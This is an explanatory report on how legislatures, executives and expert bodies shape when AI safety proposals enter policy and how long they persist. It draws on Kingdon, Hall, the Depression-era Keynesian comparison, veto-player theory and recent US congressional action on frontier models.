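# How political institutions shape when AI safety ideas enter policy and how long they last

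## What counts as a safety idea, an institution and influence

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including harm from systems more capable than today's. Researchers argued about it for years before governments acted, and governments have since acted in quite different ways. Political scientists often explain such differences by political institutions, meaning the legislatures, executives, parties and expert bodies that a proposal must pass through to become policy. Institutions may affect when a proposal gets through and how long it lasts. They may also matter less than the presence of AI companies in a country, the convictions of a single leader or the shock of an accident, so the institutional explanation needs as much testing as these alternatives.

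Any explanation of when AI safety ideas enter policy has to account for 2023, when the United States, Britain and the European Union all took steps on AI but which acted first depends on what counts as acting. In May, several hundred AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By the end of the year, the United States had an executive order with reporting duties for developers of the largest models. Britain had hosted a summit at Bletchley Park and founded an institute to test models. The European Union's negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, a statute that was already in preparation when the statement was signed.

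### Definitions

A safety idea is a claim that advanced AI may cause severe harm, or a proposal for reducing that harm, such as testing models before release. Swinkels's *How ideas matter in public policy* starts from a common definition in policy research, in which ideas are beliefs that influence the actions and attitudes of the people or institutions holding them. The definition used here leaves out influence so that a study of influence can also count the ideas that had none.

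A political institution is a lasting rule or body that determines who may propose, block, make or undo policy. Some scholars use broader definitions. Peter Hall, in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, includes any regular practice with a rule-like quality, and Béland, in *Ideas and Policy Change*, includes existing public policies. This report uses the narrower definition because otherwise a law on model testing could be both the thing to explain and part of the explanation.

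An instrument is the form a policy takes: a statute, an executive order, an agency, a budget line, a code of practice or a voluntary agreement. Entry is the date an idea first appears in an official instrument, recorded separately for binding and non-binding instruments. Persistence is how long the idea continues to affect policy, whether through its first instrument or a later one.

### Three levels of idea and three orders of change

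Safety ideas differ in how much policy they would change. A problem definition is a claim about what is wrong, for instance that a capable model could help someone build a biological weapon. A specific proposal is a remedy, such as a test for that capability. A paradigm is the wider set of assumptions about which goals policy should serve, which tools work and what counts as a problem. Paradigms are hard to observe because the people who share one rarely argue about it. Campbell (2002), in *Ideas, Politics, and Public Policy*, cites the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen's example of policymakers in the Catholic countries of southern Europe, who offered little public childcare after the Second World War because they took for granted that families would provide it.

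Hall (1993), in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, grades the changes that ideas bring about. He divides a policy into its goals, the techniques for reaching them, and the settings of those techniques. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the technique might be a pension and the setting its benefit level. A first-order change alters only the settings. A second-order change alters the techniques as well, while the ranking of goals stays much the same. A third-order change alters all three.

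In AI policy, raising a compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule) would be a first-order change. Replacing voluntary tests with a licence would be second-order. A third-order change would occur if a government that had prioritised the growth of its AI industry began to rank preventing severe harm above it, and rebuilt its policies to match. The levels of idea and the orders of change do not correspond one to one. For example, a frightening new problem definition may lead only to a lower threshold.

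Hall tested his scheme on British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 and found that different people drove different orders of change. Officials at the Treasury and the Bank of England initiated the smaller changes, with little outside interference. The third-order change, from Keynesian demand management to monetarist control of the money supply, came after inflation and unemployment rose together, contrary to the prevailing theory. Forecasts failed, and the Treasury lost its near-monopoly of authority on economic policy. Journalists and Conservative politicians then took up monetarism, and the 1979 election put its supporters in office, although most government economists were still Keynesians. If AI policy followed the same pattern, specialists could get a threshold changed without much public notice, but a new ranking of goals would require politicians to change whom they regard as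 authoritative.

Hall's scheme may not generalize, because he studied one technical field in a country with an unusually closed civil service. Later work has also questioned whether his three orders of policy change involve separate processes. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, compared budget changes at three levels of aggregation and found similar statistical distributions, which suggests a single process that usually produces small adjustments and occasionally large ones. Blyth (2013), in *Paradigms and Paradox*, argues that Hall's scheme would predict third-order change, a change of paradigm, after the global financial crisis, but none came. By the same reasoning, a serious AI accident would not guarantee a new paradigm.

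### Kingdon's streams and the policy window

The usual starting point for questions of timing is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence in which policymakers notice a problem, officials draw up possible solutions and policymakers choose the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his alternative, in which three processes, or "streams", run side by side and largely independently.

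In the problem stream, policymakers take up only a few of the many problems they could attend to. A disaster can draw attention to a problem, but that attention seldom lasts unless the disaster reinforces a worry people already had.

In the policy stream, academics, legislative staff, planning officials and interest-group analysts work on proposals, often for years. They circulate papers, testify at hearings and revise their proposals, a process Kingdon called softening. A proposal has better prospects if it looks technically feasible, fits the specialists' values, has a tolerable cost and could win acceptance from the public and elected politicians. Proposals often become narrower during this process. For example, a plan to license every frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) might become a duty to publish test results.

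The politics stream gives politicians the motive and opportunity to act. A perceived swing in the national mood or pressure from interest groups may change their minds, but in many cases action requires a new government or a new majority.

A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political situation coincide, but somebody still has to join the three. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They are politicians, lobbyists or others who have invested in a proposal and wait for a problem they can attach it to, or for a bill already moving through the legislature. If they are slow, attention moves on, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

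So a solution may well be older than the problem it ends up solving. Hall gives an example from Britain. Treasury officials had devised a new system of cash limits on departments to control public spending before the Labour government of 1974 came to office. When spending in 1974–75 rose by about £4.9 billion more than published plans could explain, they had the system ready to offer the chancellor.

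Kingdon's framework allows for the influence of institutions but does not specify what they do. For example, an American president can raise a problem and still be unable to get a solution through Congress. Cairney and Zahariadis think the framework fits Britain less obviously, since one party can dominate Parliament there, although researchers increasingly study British policy as the work of several levels of government. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım focus on the unspecified role of institutions and ask which ones shape each stream in different countries. Kingdon was also explaining how issues reach the agenda, which they can do without leading to a policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses "adoption" only for the later point at which a government formally selects one of several competing ideas.

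The framework is popular but imprecise. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use Kingdon's terms without sharing his definitions. The policy window is especially easy to misuse. If a researcher infers that a window was open because a law passed, the window can't explain why the law passed. It can help explain the law only if the signs of an open window, such as a newly elected government and a draft already in circulation, were on record before the decision. It also helps to look for cases where the same signs were present but no law followed.

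### Dating entry and persistence

An idea's progress through government can be dated at several points. The first official mention, perhaps in a minister's speech or a committee report, shows that the idea has received attention and comes before entry in the strict sense. Entry can be dated from either the first non-binding instrument or the first binding duty. First enforcement occurs when an authority first issues an order, imposes a fine or brings a prosecution under that duty. A lack of enforcement may mean that everyone is complying or that nobody is checking. Repeal or replacement ends the instrument, though the idea may survive.

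The choice among these dates can reverse a comparison. Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmark, take up the same safety idea, that developers should test advanced models before release. Arden's executive negotiates a voluntary agreement with companies, while Belmark's legislature goes straight to a statute. For simplicity, each statute takes effect on the day it passes.

| Measure | Arden | Belmark | Who was first |
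|---|---|---|---|
| First official mention | March, year 1 | January, year 2 | Arden, by 10 months |
| First non-binding instrument | November, year 1 | None | Arden |
| First binding duty | June, year 4 | February, year 3 | Belmark, by 16 months |
| First enforcement | None by end of year 5 | May, year 4 | Belmark |

A scholar who believes that strong executives lead to early action can cite Arden's voluntary agreement, which came 15 months before Belmark had any instrument. A scholar who favors legislatures can reply that Belmark's regulator had fined a developer before Arden's companies were under any duty. Both are right about the dates, so unless they agree beforehand which kind of entry their theories are about, each can keep citing the case as support.

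Persistence poses a similar problem. Suppose that a new government in Arden cancels the voluntary agreement in June of year 3, and the year 4 statute reuses its testing procedure. The agreement lasted 19 months, but the idea continues in the statute. A text can also outlive its effect. Margaret Thatcher's government announced strict targets for the growth of the money supply in March 1980, but by 1985, on Hall's account, the central targets were largely notional, which a repeal date alone would not show.

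It is also hard to measure how long recent instruments last, a familiar problem in the study of survival times. A rule made in 2023 and still in force in 2026 has lasted three years so far, and nobody knows when it will end. Treating three years as its full lifespan would make recent rules look short-lived, while excluding rules still in force would leave only those that had already ended.

### Proving that an idea made a difference

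Even exact dates show only that an idea came before a policy, not that it caused the policy. A government may cite an idea to justify a decision it made for other reasons. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced its limits on bank lending with a system that relied mainly on interest rates. Its officials had found the old controls increasingly unworkable. Hall writes that the Treasury gave the scheme a cursory review and then promoted it to ministers as a way to encourage competition among banks, which suited the Conservative platform. A historian who had only the government's public statements would overstate how much the idea of competition influenced the decision. Similarly, a government might found an AI testing institute to attract talent or prestige but publicly cite catastrophic risk as the reason.

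Campbell complains that studies of ideas often fail to identify the mechanism that leads from an idea to a policy, and that claims about the importance of the right framing tend to lack a comparison. Swinkels reviewed 71 articles and found that most did not specify a research design. The articles also defined ideas differently. About 31% treated an idea as a belief that people hold, about 20% as a tool of persuasion and about 28% as a framework shared across an institution or society; the rest mixed these definitions. The choice of definition affects whether an idea can be influential when the person using it is insincere. If a minister who cares nothing about AI risk wins a vote by talking about it, the idea had no influence on the minister's motives but considerable influence on the result.

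One remedy is to compare decisions made under similar pressures but with different ideas. Hall compares the Conservative government of Edward Heath, elected in 1970, with Thatcher's first government of 1979–83. Both had promised lower inflation, lower taxes and a smaller role for the state, and both met rising unemployment and strong demands to stimulate the economy. Heath gave in to those demands, but Thatcher refused. Hall argues that Thatcher had a worked-out theory that gave her reasons to refuse, while Heath had only Keynesian theory, which supported stimulus. The comparison is suggestive, but Thatcher had also watched Heath fail, as Hall acknowledges, and two governments nearly a decade apart differ in more than their economic ideas.

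"Influence" also covers several relationships, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Craig Parsons, a political scientist at the University of Oregon, distinguishes four ways that ideas and power combine.

People who already hold an idea may come to power for unrelated reasons. To show this, a researcher would need dated statements of the belief from before they took office, evidence that they gained power for other reasons, and a decision that others in the same position would probably not have made. An example would be a legislator who had long worried about AI, became a committee chair through seniority, and advanced a bill that the likely alternative chair would have let die.

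Alternatively, the idea itself may help its holders gain power. Evidence for this has to show that the idea brought them votes, money or appointments they would otherwise have lacked. Thatcher's rise partly fits each description. Monetarism helped her and her allies challenge their own party's leadership. In the general election, however, Hall thinks Labour's policy failures probably counted for more than the appeal of monetarism, so at that stage its supporters won largely for other reasons.

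An idea may also make a new coalition possible. A testing requirement, for example, might unite legislators who fear losing control of AI with others who worry about terrorism. Evidence for this would include records showing that the groups voted differently on earlier bills, and correspondence showing that the idea brought them together. The best evidence would be that one group withdrew its support after the sponsor removed the idea from a draft.

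Finally, an idea may guide the design or redesign of an institution that later influences policy. Founding documents can link the idea to the design, but they cannot show that the design had any effect. Evidence of an effect has to come from later decisions that follow from the institution's mandate or routines, preferably made by officials who do not share the founders' beliefs. For example, Thatcher promoted sympathetic or pliable civil servants, and by 1982 the routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England had moved decisively towards monetarism. Her appointees were still in place, so we cannot tell from those years whether the routines would have lasted without them.

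None of the four treats ideas and institutions as rival causes. Electoral rules may decide whether people who hold an idea win office, and their beliefs may then shape what they do there. Béland argues that ideas become decisive only under particular institutional and political conditions. This is plausible, but stated so generally that it is almost impossible to refute. A researcher could test it by naming the conditions in advance and tracing the same idea through countries where those conditions differ.

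## The classic comparison: how Keynesian economics entered policy in Sweden, Britain and the United States

The best-known test of this kind concerns economic policy in the Great Depression. Keynesian policy means government borrowing and spending to reduce unemployment. The British economist John Maynard Keynes developed the theory behind it, which challenged the older doctrine that governments should balance their budgets and let business recover by itself.

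Sweden's Social Democrats began a recovery programme financed by borrowing soon after they took office in 1932, four years before Keynes published his *General Theory*. The US government ran its first deliberate deficit in 1938, and Britain, Keynes's own country, tried nothing comparable before the Second World War. *State Structures and the Possibilities for “Keynesian” Responses to the Great Depression* (Weir and Skocpol, 1985) attributes these differences mainly to how each state was organised. Bengtsson (2015) explains their reasoning in detail in a Swedish summary, *Keynesianism i Storbritannien, USA och Sverige på 1930-talet*.

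They first reject an explanation based on the strength of the working class. Britain had strong unions and a well-organised Labour Party, so on that theory it should have had the most advanced policy. They also doubt that the presence of clever economists explains much, since Britain had Keynes. They ask instead whether the agencies in charge of economic policy were "open or closed to the development or use of innovative perspectives".

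### Three states in the Depression

In the 1920s a national body in Sweden ran public works for the unemployed. The Social Democrats disliked the terms and proposed public works at union wages instead. This led fairly easily to the argument that the government should borrow to pay for useful works during a slump. So the party had developed the core of its programme before the crisis, by criticising an existing policy.

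Swedish economists also took part in policymaking regularly through official commissions, where they studied problems at length with civil servants and politicians, often before anyone had drafted a bill. One commission, on unemployment, included Ernst Wigforss, who became the Social Democrats' finance minister. Brinley Thomas, a researcher at the London School of Economics who studied Sweden at the time, noticed that economists there could take part in party politics without losing their authority. He also thought Sweden could coordinate monetary and budget policy unusually well, because the state owned the central bank and the bank answered to a parliamentary committee. Weir and Skocpol trace this style of policymaking back to the central administrative boards of the seventeenth century.

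The programme still needed votes, which the Social Democrats obtained from the Agrarian Party in 1933 through the "cow trade", a deal that exchanged farm subsidies for support for the unemployed. Weir and Skocpol concede that most economists credit Sweden's recovery more to devaluation than to the spending.

Britain had national unemployment insurance, and Labour spent the 1920s fighting over the level of benefits, which did not lead so naturally to a theory of public investment. The Treasury controlled government spending, and its permanent officials believed in balanced budgets. Keynes could put his case to advisory bodies such as the Macmillan Committee and the Economic Advisory Council, but they had no power to act on it.

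The British Treasury adopted the Keynesian instruments it could reconcile with its existing views, according to Oliver and Pemberton's *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy*. By the end of the 1930s it was managing demand to some extent, running a regional policy and controlling overseas investment. But it would not accept high employment as a goal of economic policy, and it remained committed to balanced budgets. In Hall's terms, officials changed their techniques so that they could keep their goals.

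The United States had no national unemployment programme to build on and no established corps of senior officials to defend the old doctrine. Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up emergency agencies and staffed them with outsiders, so economists with new ideas could join the government fairly easily. But their influence depended on personal access and on agencies that might not last. Roosevelt was still trying to balance the budget when the economy slumped again in 1937, and he accepted a deliberate deficit only after that.

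Making such a policy permanent required approval from Congress, where southern Democrats, farm interests and Republicans combined to limit the New Deal. The federal government also worked less smoothly with state and local governments than Sweden's national government did with its municipalities, and it had no equivalent of the Swedish commissions. The United States eventually adopted what Weir and Skocpol call "commercial Keynesianism", which relied on tax cuts and consumer demand. They contrast it with Sweden's "social Keynesianism", which was built around public spending.

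Hugh Heclo's earlier history of unemployment insurance and old-age assistance in Britain and Sweden supports part of this account. As Skocpol reports in a 1982 essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Heclo found that civil servants contributed more to these policies than parties or interest groups did, and that they usually framed a new policy as a correction of the last one. He found this in both countries, though more strongly in Sweden. So British officials were strong too, and on economic policy their strength was part of the reason outsiders found it so hard to change their minds.

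### Hall's three tests

Hall and a dozen other contributors extended the comparison to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Scandinavia in *The Political Power of Economic Ideas* (1989). Hall proposed that a new economic idea needs three kinds of viability to become policy. It is economically viable if it appears to solve the country's problems at the time. It is administratively viable if officials find it compatible with their established views and have the means to carry it out. It is politically viable if it helps politicians win and keep support, which depends on the governing party's aims and on what voters associate with the idea.

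Margaret Weir's chapter on Britain and the United States is mostly about administration. The American government let new advisers in quickly, but authority was so scattered that they struggled to keep their policy in place. In Britain, where authority was concentrated, the Treasury kept Keynesian goals out of policy for years. But once senior officials had accepted those goals, the same concentration of authority helped spread them through the whole government. If Weir is right, an institution that delays an idea's entry into policy may also help it last longer.

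Keynesian ideas initially failed all three tests in West Germany. Exports supplied the demand that Keynesians wanted the state to create, so the economic need seemed slight. The independent central bank put stable prices first. The governing Christian Democrats had built their appeal on the "social market economy", which left little room for managing demand. West Germany passed a Keynesian law on growth and stability only in 1967, after a recession and after the Social Democrats had joined the government. In France, Keynes had few followers before the war, but afterwards senior officials took up his ideas as part of a drive to modernise the economy.

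Finland fits the institutional argument less well. It was part of Sweden until 1809 and inherited much of the Swedish administrative tradition, including central boards and official inquiries, yet its postwar governments kept to cautious budgets. That tradition was evidently not enough to bring Keynesian ideas into policy. Finland's labour movement was divided, and its Social Democrats were far less dominant than Sweden's.

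Hall's tests are a useful checklist, but their results, like policy windows, are easy to infer from the outcome, since almost any policy a government adopted looks politically viable in retrospect. The administrative test is the easiest to apply in advance, because a researcher can find out who staffs a ministry, whom they consult and what they already administer before the government decides.

### Coalitions of economic interests

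Gourevitch (1984), in *Breaking with orthodoxy*, instead explains economic policy by alliances between social groups. He compares Britain, Germany, the United States, France and Sweden, which all first responded to the Depression with deflation, meaning cuts in wages, prices and public spending. In every country, labour, agriculture and parts of business then became willing to abandon that policy. Governments stimulated demand where politicians managed to combine these groups, and each combination produced a different policy.

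Sweden had the most explicit bargain. After the 1936 election showed that the cow trade would hold, export-oriented businesses settled with the unions in the Saltsjöbaden agreement of 1938. Britain kept organised labour out of the governing coalition and never tried demand stimulus. Nazi Germany destroyed the unions, found mass support elsewhere and went furthest with deficit spending.

*Politics in Hard Times* (Gourevitch 1986) strengthens the challenge to institutionalists by comparing countries over a longer period. When world prices fell after 1873, Germany, France, Sweden and the United States all protected their industries with tariffs, although their states were organised very differently. Britain kept free trade, which suited its leading industries and its financial sector. In this case, producers' interests predict policy well and state structure adds little. Gourevitch gives institutions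 a larger part in the 1930s, when parties and interest groups had become better organised, but he still describes them as prisms that refract the pressure of social groups, with no effect independent of those groups.

Weir and Skocpol accept that the Swedish programme could not have passed without the Agrarians, but they reply that the state's way of making policy helped the alliance to form, and that economists made agreement easier by arguing that workers and farmers could both gain. This fits a finding that Campbell reports from several researchers, that people's ideas affect how they define their interests. The Social Democrats had also worked out their public works proposals before the alliance formed, so the alliance can explain why the programme passed but not where its contents came from.

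Some of Gourevitch's evidence also supports the institutionalists. Unions in Britain and Germany proposed deficit-financed public works, but their allied labour parties rejected the proposals. Workers' economic interests can't have settled the matter if their unions and parties disagreed about it.

Perhaps the best evidence for the institutional explanation comes from within one country. Skocpol and Finegold's *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal* compares two American programmes of 1933, one for industry and one for agriculture. Industrialists were well organised and got most of what they asked for, but the National Recovery Administration, set up to coordinate them, broke down within two years. Farmers disagreed about what they wanted but still did well. Skocpol and Finegold argue that this was because the Department of Agriculture already had experienced administrators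 and economists, while the recovery agency had to improvise and rely on the businesses it was meant to supervise. Neither programme was Keynesian, so the comparison bears more on whether governments can carry out their policies than on how they choose them. But it holds the president, Congress and the Depression constant, which no comparison between countries can do.

### The war and the shortage of cases

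Oliver and Pemberton distinguish a Keynesian revolution in economic theory, which won over most academic economists within a decade of 1936, from a separate one in British administration, which they doubt would have happened without the Second World War. The war forced the state to take control of much of the economy and to restrain the inflation that the war created. The 1941 budget therefore used Keynesian methods to hold demand down, the opposite of their original purpose. In 1944 the government committed itself to high and stable employment.

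An institutionalist can answer that the war changed policy partly through institutions. It brought Keynes and younger economists such as James Meade into government, and by 1941 they had a permanent base in a new Economic Section. Officials, rather than rival parties, then fought out the change of policy. This is a fair reply, but the Treasury's closed structure was much the same in 1938 as in 1932, so while it may explain why Britain waited, it cannot explain why Britain stopped waiting when it did.

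The larger problem is the number of cases. The main conditions in the three countries line up almost perfectly:

| | Sweden | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment policy before 1930 | National public works | National insurance | No national programme |
| Economists' access | Regular, through commissions | Advisory only, under a dominant Treasury | Irregular, through new agencies and personal contacts |
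| Farmers and labour | Explicit bargain | No alliance | Loose alliance among Democrats |
| Policy by 1939 | Borrowing for public works | Balanced budgets as the aim | Deliberate deficit from 1938 |

Sweden had both the open administration and the coalition, Britain had neither, and the United States had some of each. A scholar could drop either the second row or the third and still explain the outcomes. More countries would help, as Finland does, but each one also brings new differences. Oliver and Pemberton cite the political scientist Evan Lieberman's suggestion that researchers cover longer periods instead. When researchers follow one country for decades, many of its features stay the same, although a war can change many of them at once.

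The three countries may not have been dealing with the same idea. Weir and Skocpol end by suggesting that "Keynesianism" was partly a label people later attached to policies with other origins. Bengtsson calls this a somewhat provocative conclusion, directed at those who believe that ideas cause policy. If they are right, Sweden mostly devised a similar remedy of its own rather than adopting Keynes's idea early.

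### Predictions for a new idea

The institutional argument is still worth applying to other subjects, provided its predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong. If it is right, a proposal should enter policy sooner where it extends or corrects an existing state programme, and also where specialists have regular contact with officials before a decision is due. Where outsiders lack that access, officials should adopt the idea late and in pieces, taking new instruments while keeping their old goals. Early adoption by countries with no related programme and no channel for outside experts would be evidence against the argument.

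Weir's contrast suggests that institutions that help new ideas enter policy may also make them easier to drop. A government with many points of access would probably try new ideas early and drop them easily, while a centralised one would resist them for longer but then stay committed to those it adopted. A shock is likely to speed up adoption most where it changes who gives advice or whose support the government needs. Access that existed in one crisis may be gone by the next. Mudge (2015), in *Explaining Political Tunnel Vision*, compares the institutions behind alternative economic thinking in the 1930s with those after 2008, when Europe's centre-left parties had no definite alternative to austerity.

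If Gourevitch is right, countries with similar alignments of economic interests should adopt similar policies whatever their institutions, as they did with tariffs after 1873. The most informative comparisons will therefore be between countries with similar interests but different institutions, or with similar institutions but different interests.

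## Legislatures: how many consents a law needs

A researcher can make Weir's contrast between concentrated and scattered authority more exact by listing every person or body that must consent to a change in the law. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls these veto players. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous and their preferences move further apart. A constitution creates some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, and party politics creates others, such as a small party whose votes keep a coalition in office.

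### Three players on one line

Suppose that a president, a senate and a house must all approve any law on AI. They disagree only about how much control the state should have over advanced models, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (a licence for every model). The president prefers 30, the senate 50 and the house 60. Each accepts any proposal that is closer to its preferred level than existing policy is.

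Policy starts at 35, because general laws on fraud and product safety already give the state some control. The president would accept only levels between 25 and 35, and the senate only levels between 35 and 65, so no change can satisfy both.

In Tsebelis's terms, the winset of an existing policy is the set of alternatives that all the necessary players prefer to it. Here the winset is empty. The core is the set of all policies whose winset is empty. When all the players must agree and their preferences lie on one line, the core runs from the lowest preferred level to the highest, here from 30 to 60. Any move within that range brings policy closer to one player's preferred level and takes it further from another's.

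Now suppose that models become far more capable while the law and everyone's preferences stay the same. The same law now gives the state less control, equivalent to a level of 10.

| Player | Preferred level | Accepts if policy stands at 35 | Accepts if policy stands at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 30 | 25 to 35 | 10 to 50 |
| Senate | 50 | 35 to 65 | 10 to 90 |
| House | 60 | 35 to 85 | 10 to 100 |
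| All three | | Nothing | 10 to 50 |

A law is now possible, and its content depends on who proposes it. The president would propose 30, while the house would propose just under 50, the most the president would accept. Tsebelis calls the player who proposes the law the agenda-setter. The agenda-setter has more influence over the law's content when the winset is large.

Suppose the house writes the law, and a later president would prefer a level of 5. He cannot repeal it, because both chambers prefer it to anything weaker. If he had taken office before the law passed, with policy at 10, he would have blocked any increase. The need for three consents therefore delays a safety idea's entry into statute and then protects it. If the house could legislate alone, it would set the level at 60 immediately, but the next majority could undo the law just as quickly.

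Tsebelis's prediction concerns changes that need several consents. It seems to contradict Weir, who found that new ideas entered quickly in the United States but had only a weak hold because authority was scattered. But Roosevelt's economists entered through emergency agencies that the executive could staff on its own. A country can therefore adopt an idea quickly by executive action and still take a long time to put it into a statute.

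The example also shows why counting veto players can mislead. If the law needed a fourth consent, from someone who preferred a level of 45, the core would still run from 30 to 60 and change would be no harder. Tsebelis calls this absorption. In 1999 he tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, and found that governments passed fewer significant laws when their member parties stood further apart. Labour law suits such a test because parties divide on it from left to right and their positions are fairly easy to measure, whereas they divide much less neatly on AI safety.

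### The gridlock interval in the next Congress

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to the United States, where a simple majority in each chamber is often not enough. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill by filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Krehbiel looks for the legislator whose vote would complete each of these majorities.

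Suppose the senators are ranked from number 1, who wants the most control over AI, to number 100, who wants the least, and the president's views are close to senator 100's. A bill to increase control needs 67 votes to survive his veto, so it fails unless senator 67 prefers it to existing policy. A bill to reduce control has the president's support but still needs 60 votes to end debate. Counting down from senator 100, the sixtieth vote belongs to senator 41. Any existing policy between the levels that senators 41 and 67 prefer will therefore stay as it is. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. If the president is willing to sign a bill that increases control, senator 60 replaces senator 67 and the interval shrinks.

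The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 seats in the House, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If members vote strictly by party, with Democrats wanting more control and Republicans less, each side falls short as follows when the new Congress sits in January 2027:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats short by | Republicans short by |
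|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 | 0 | Up to 45 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | Not needed |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 | Not needed |

The House figures are upper limits because the reported totals leave three seats unassigned, and all the override figures assume that every member votes. Republicans need no override because President Trump would presumably sign a bill that loosened the rules. Four Republican senators would be enough to send a Democratic bill to Trump's desk, but if he vetoed it, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Republicans would need at least sixteen Democratic senators to repeal the law later.

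A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote rule, but the veto is in the Constitution. Democrats could therefore remove the 60-vote rule and still lack the votes to override a veto.

Two recent bills show how much the 60-vote rule matters even on popular subjects. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill asking state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. It then stalled in the Senate on a 57–43 vote, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) recounts. In November the Senate passed a major bill on environmental permits by 63 to 32, with more than a dozen Democrats in favour, so divided preferences clearly do not rule out all legislation. But Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) attributes that bill to two years of negotiation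 between senior members of both parties, and notes that Trump strongly supported it.

Krehbiel's theory also explains a finding that surprised many scholars. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that Congress passed important laws at about the same rate whether or not one party held both chambers and the presidency. Krehbiel argues that one-party control often changes little because few majorities reach 60 senators. The parties split control of the presidency and Congress in 2023–24, and Republicans held both in 2025–26. Neither Congress had enacted a law imposing duties on frontier developers by early December 2026.

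The count of consents is less certain than it looks, because senators do not divide neatly by party and Trump's position depends on the bill. Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has backed some of the strictest AI proposals. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Trump has warned that burdensome regulation could lose the United States its lead but has spoken in favour of a "kill switch", a built-in means of shutting down a dangerous system.

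The predicted protection for enacted laws has limits too. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) tracked every US federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. Terminations and restructurings were common, especially when the party balance in Congress had shifted far from what it was when the programme was created. A large enough change of membership moves the pivotal voters, and annual budget decisions let opponents weaken a programme without repealing its statute.

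### Long stability and sudden change

Veto-player theory explains why policies stay the same better than it explains how they eventually change. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that many American policies changed very little for long periods and then a great deal in a short time. They called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

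In Baumgartner and Jones's account, Congress cannot examine every subject at once, so it leaves most of them to small groups of specialists, officials and interested legislators. They call such a group a policy monopoly if it shares a favourable picture of its subject and controls the venue where decisions are made. Critics break the monopoly by changing that picture and by taking the issue to committees, courts or states that the group does not control. Each new venue attracts more attention, which can bring in still more venues.

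Nuclear power is one of their main cases. After the Second World War, Congress gave the subject to a single Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which promoted the industry it oversaw. In the late 1960s and 1970s, opponents gained ground largely by bypassing the joint committee and raising safety concerns before other committees, regulators, courts and state governments. The industry lost its favourable public image, and in 1977 Congress abolished the joint committee.

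In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues tested the general pattern statistically, using yearly changes in public spending from several Western democracies. The changes followed a power function, in which large changes are rare but still occur. For example, if the frequency of changes above a given size falls with the square of that size, changes of at least 40% are a quarter as common as changes of at least 20%. If governments adjusted spending smoothly to many independent pressures, the changes should roughly follow a normal curve, with very large ones almost unknown.

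The pattern appeared in both parliamentary and presidential systems, so no particular constitution can be its cause. Jones and colleagues attribute its general shape to how people and organisations process information, and find that formal institutions are related to how extreme it becomes. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen had reported in 2003 that changes within American government also became more abrupt at later stages, where decisions take more effort. Hearings responded to events fairly readily, while budgets and statutes changed less often and in larger jumps.

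Tsebelis and Jones's group seem to disagree about the size of change. Tsebelis expects many distant veto players to permit only small steps, because they leave a small winset. Jones and colleagues expect resistance to build up pressure for a large step. The three-player example can fit both claims. No change was possible while policy stood at 35, but after the technology had moved it to 10, the same players could agree to a jump of almost 40 points. Rapid technical change could therefore turn years of inaction into a large law without anyone's values changing. The budget evidence describes thousands of changes, so one AI statute could not test this. Legislatures also have to pass a budget every year, but they don't have to pass new regulation.

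### Frontier models in Congress, 2023–2026

American legislators took up advanced AI early. In September 2023 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of the most capable models. The same autumn, Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, invited company heads and researchers to private forums. The forums led to a 2024 report by a bipartisan working group, which recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In February 2024 the House set up a 24-member task force to make recommendations but not write legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*.

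Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have barred companies from deploying advanced models until they had joined a federal evaluation programme. It did not become law. As of January 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by a law firm, showed one enacted measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act against intimate images published without consent. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2.

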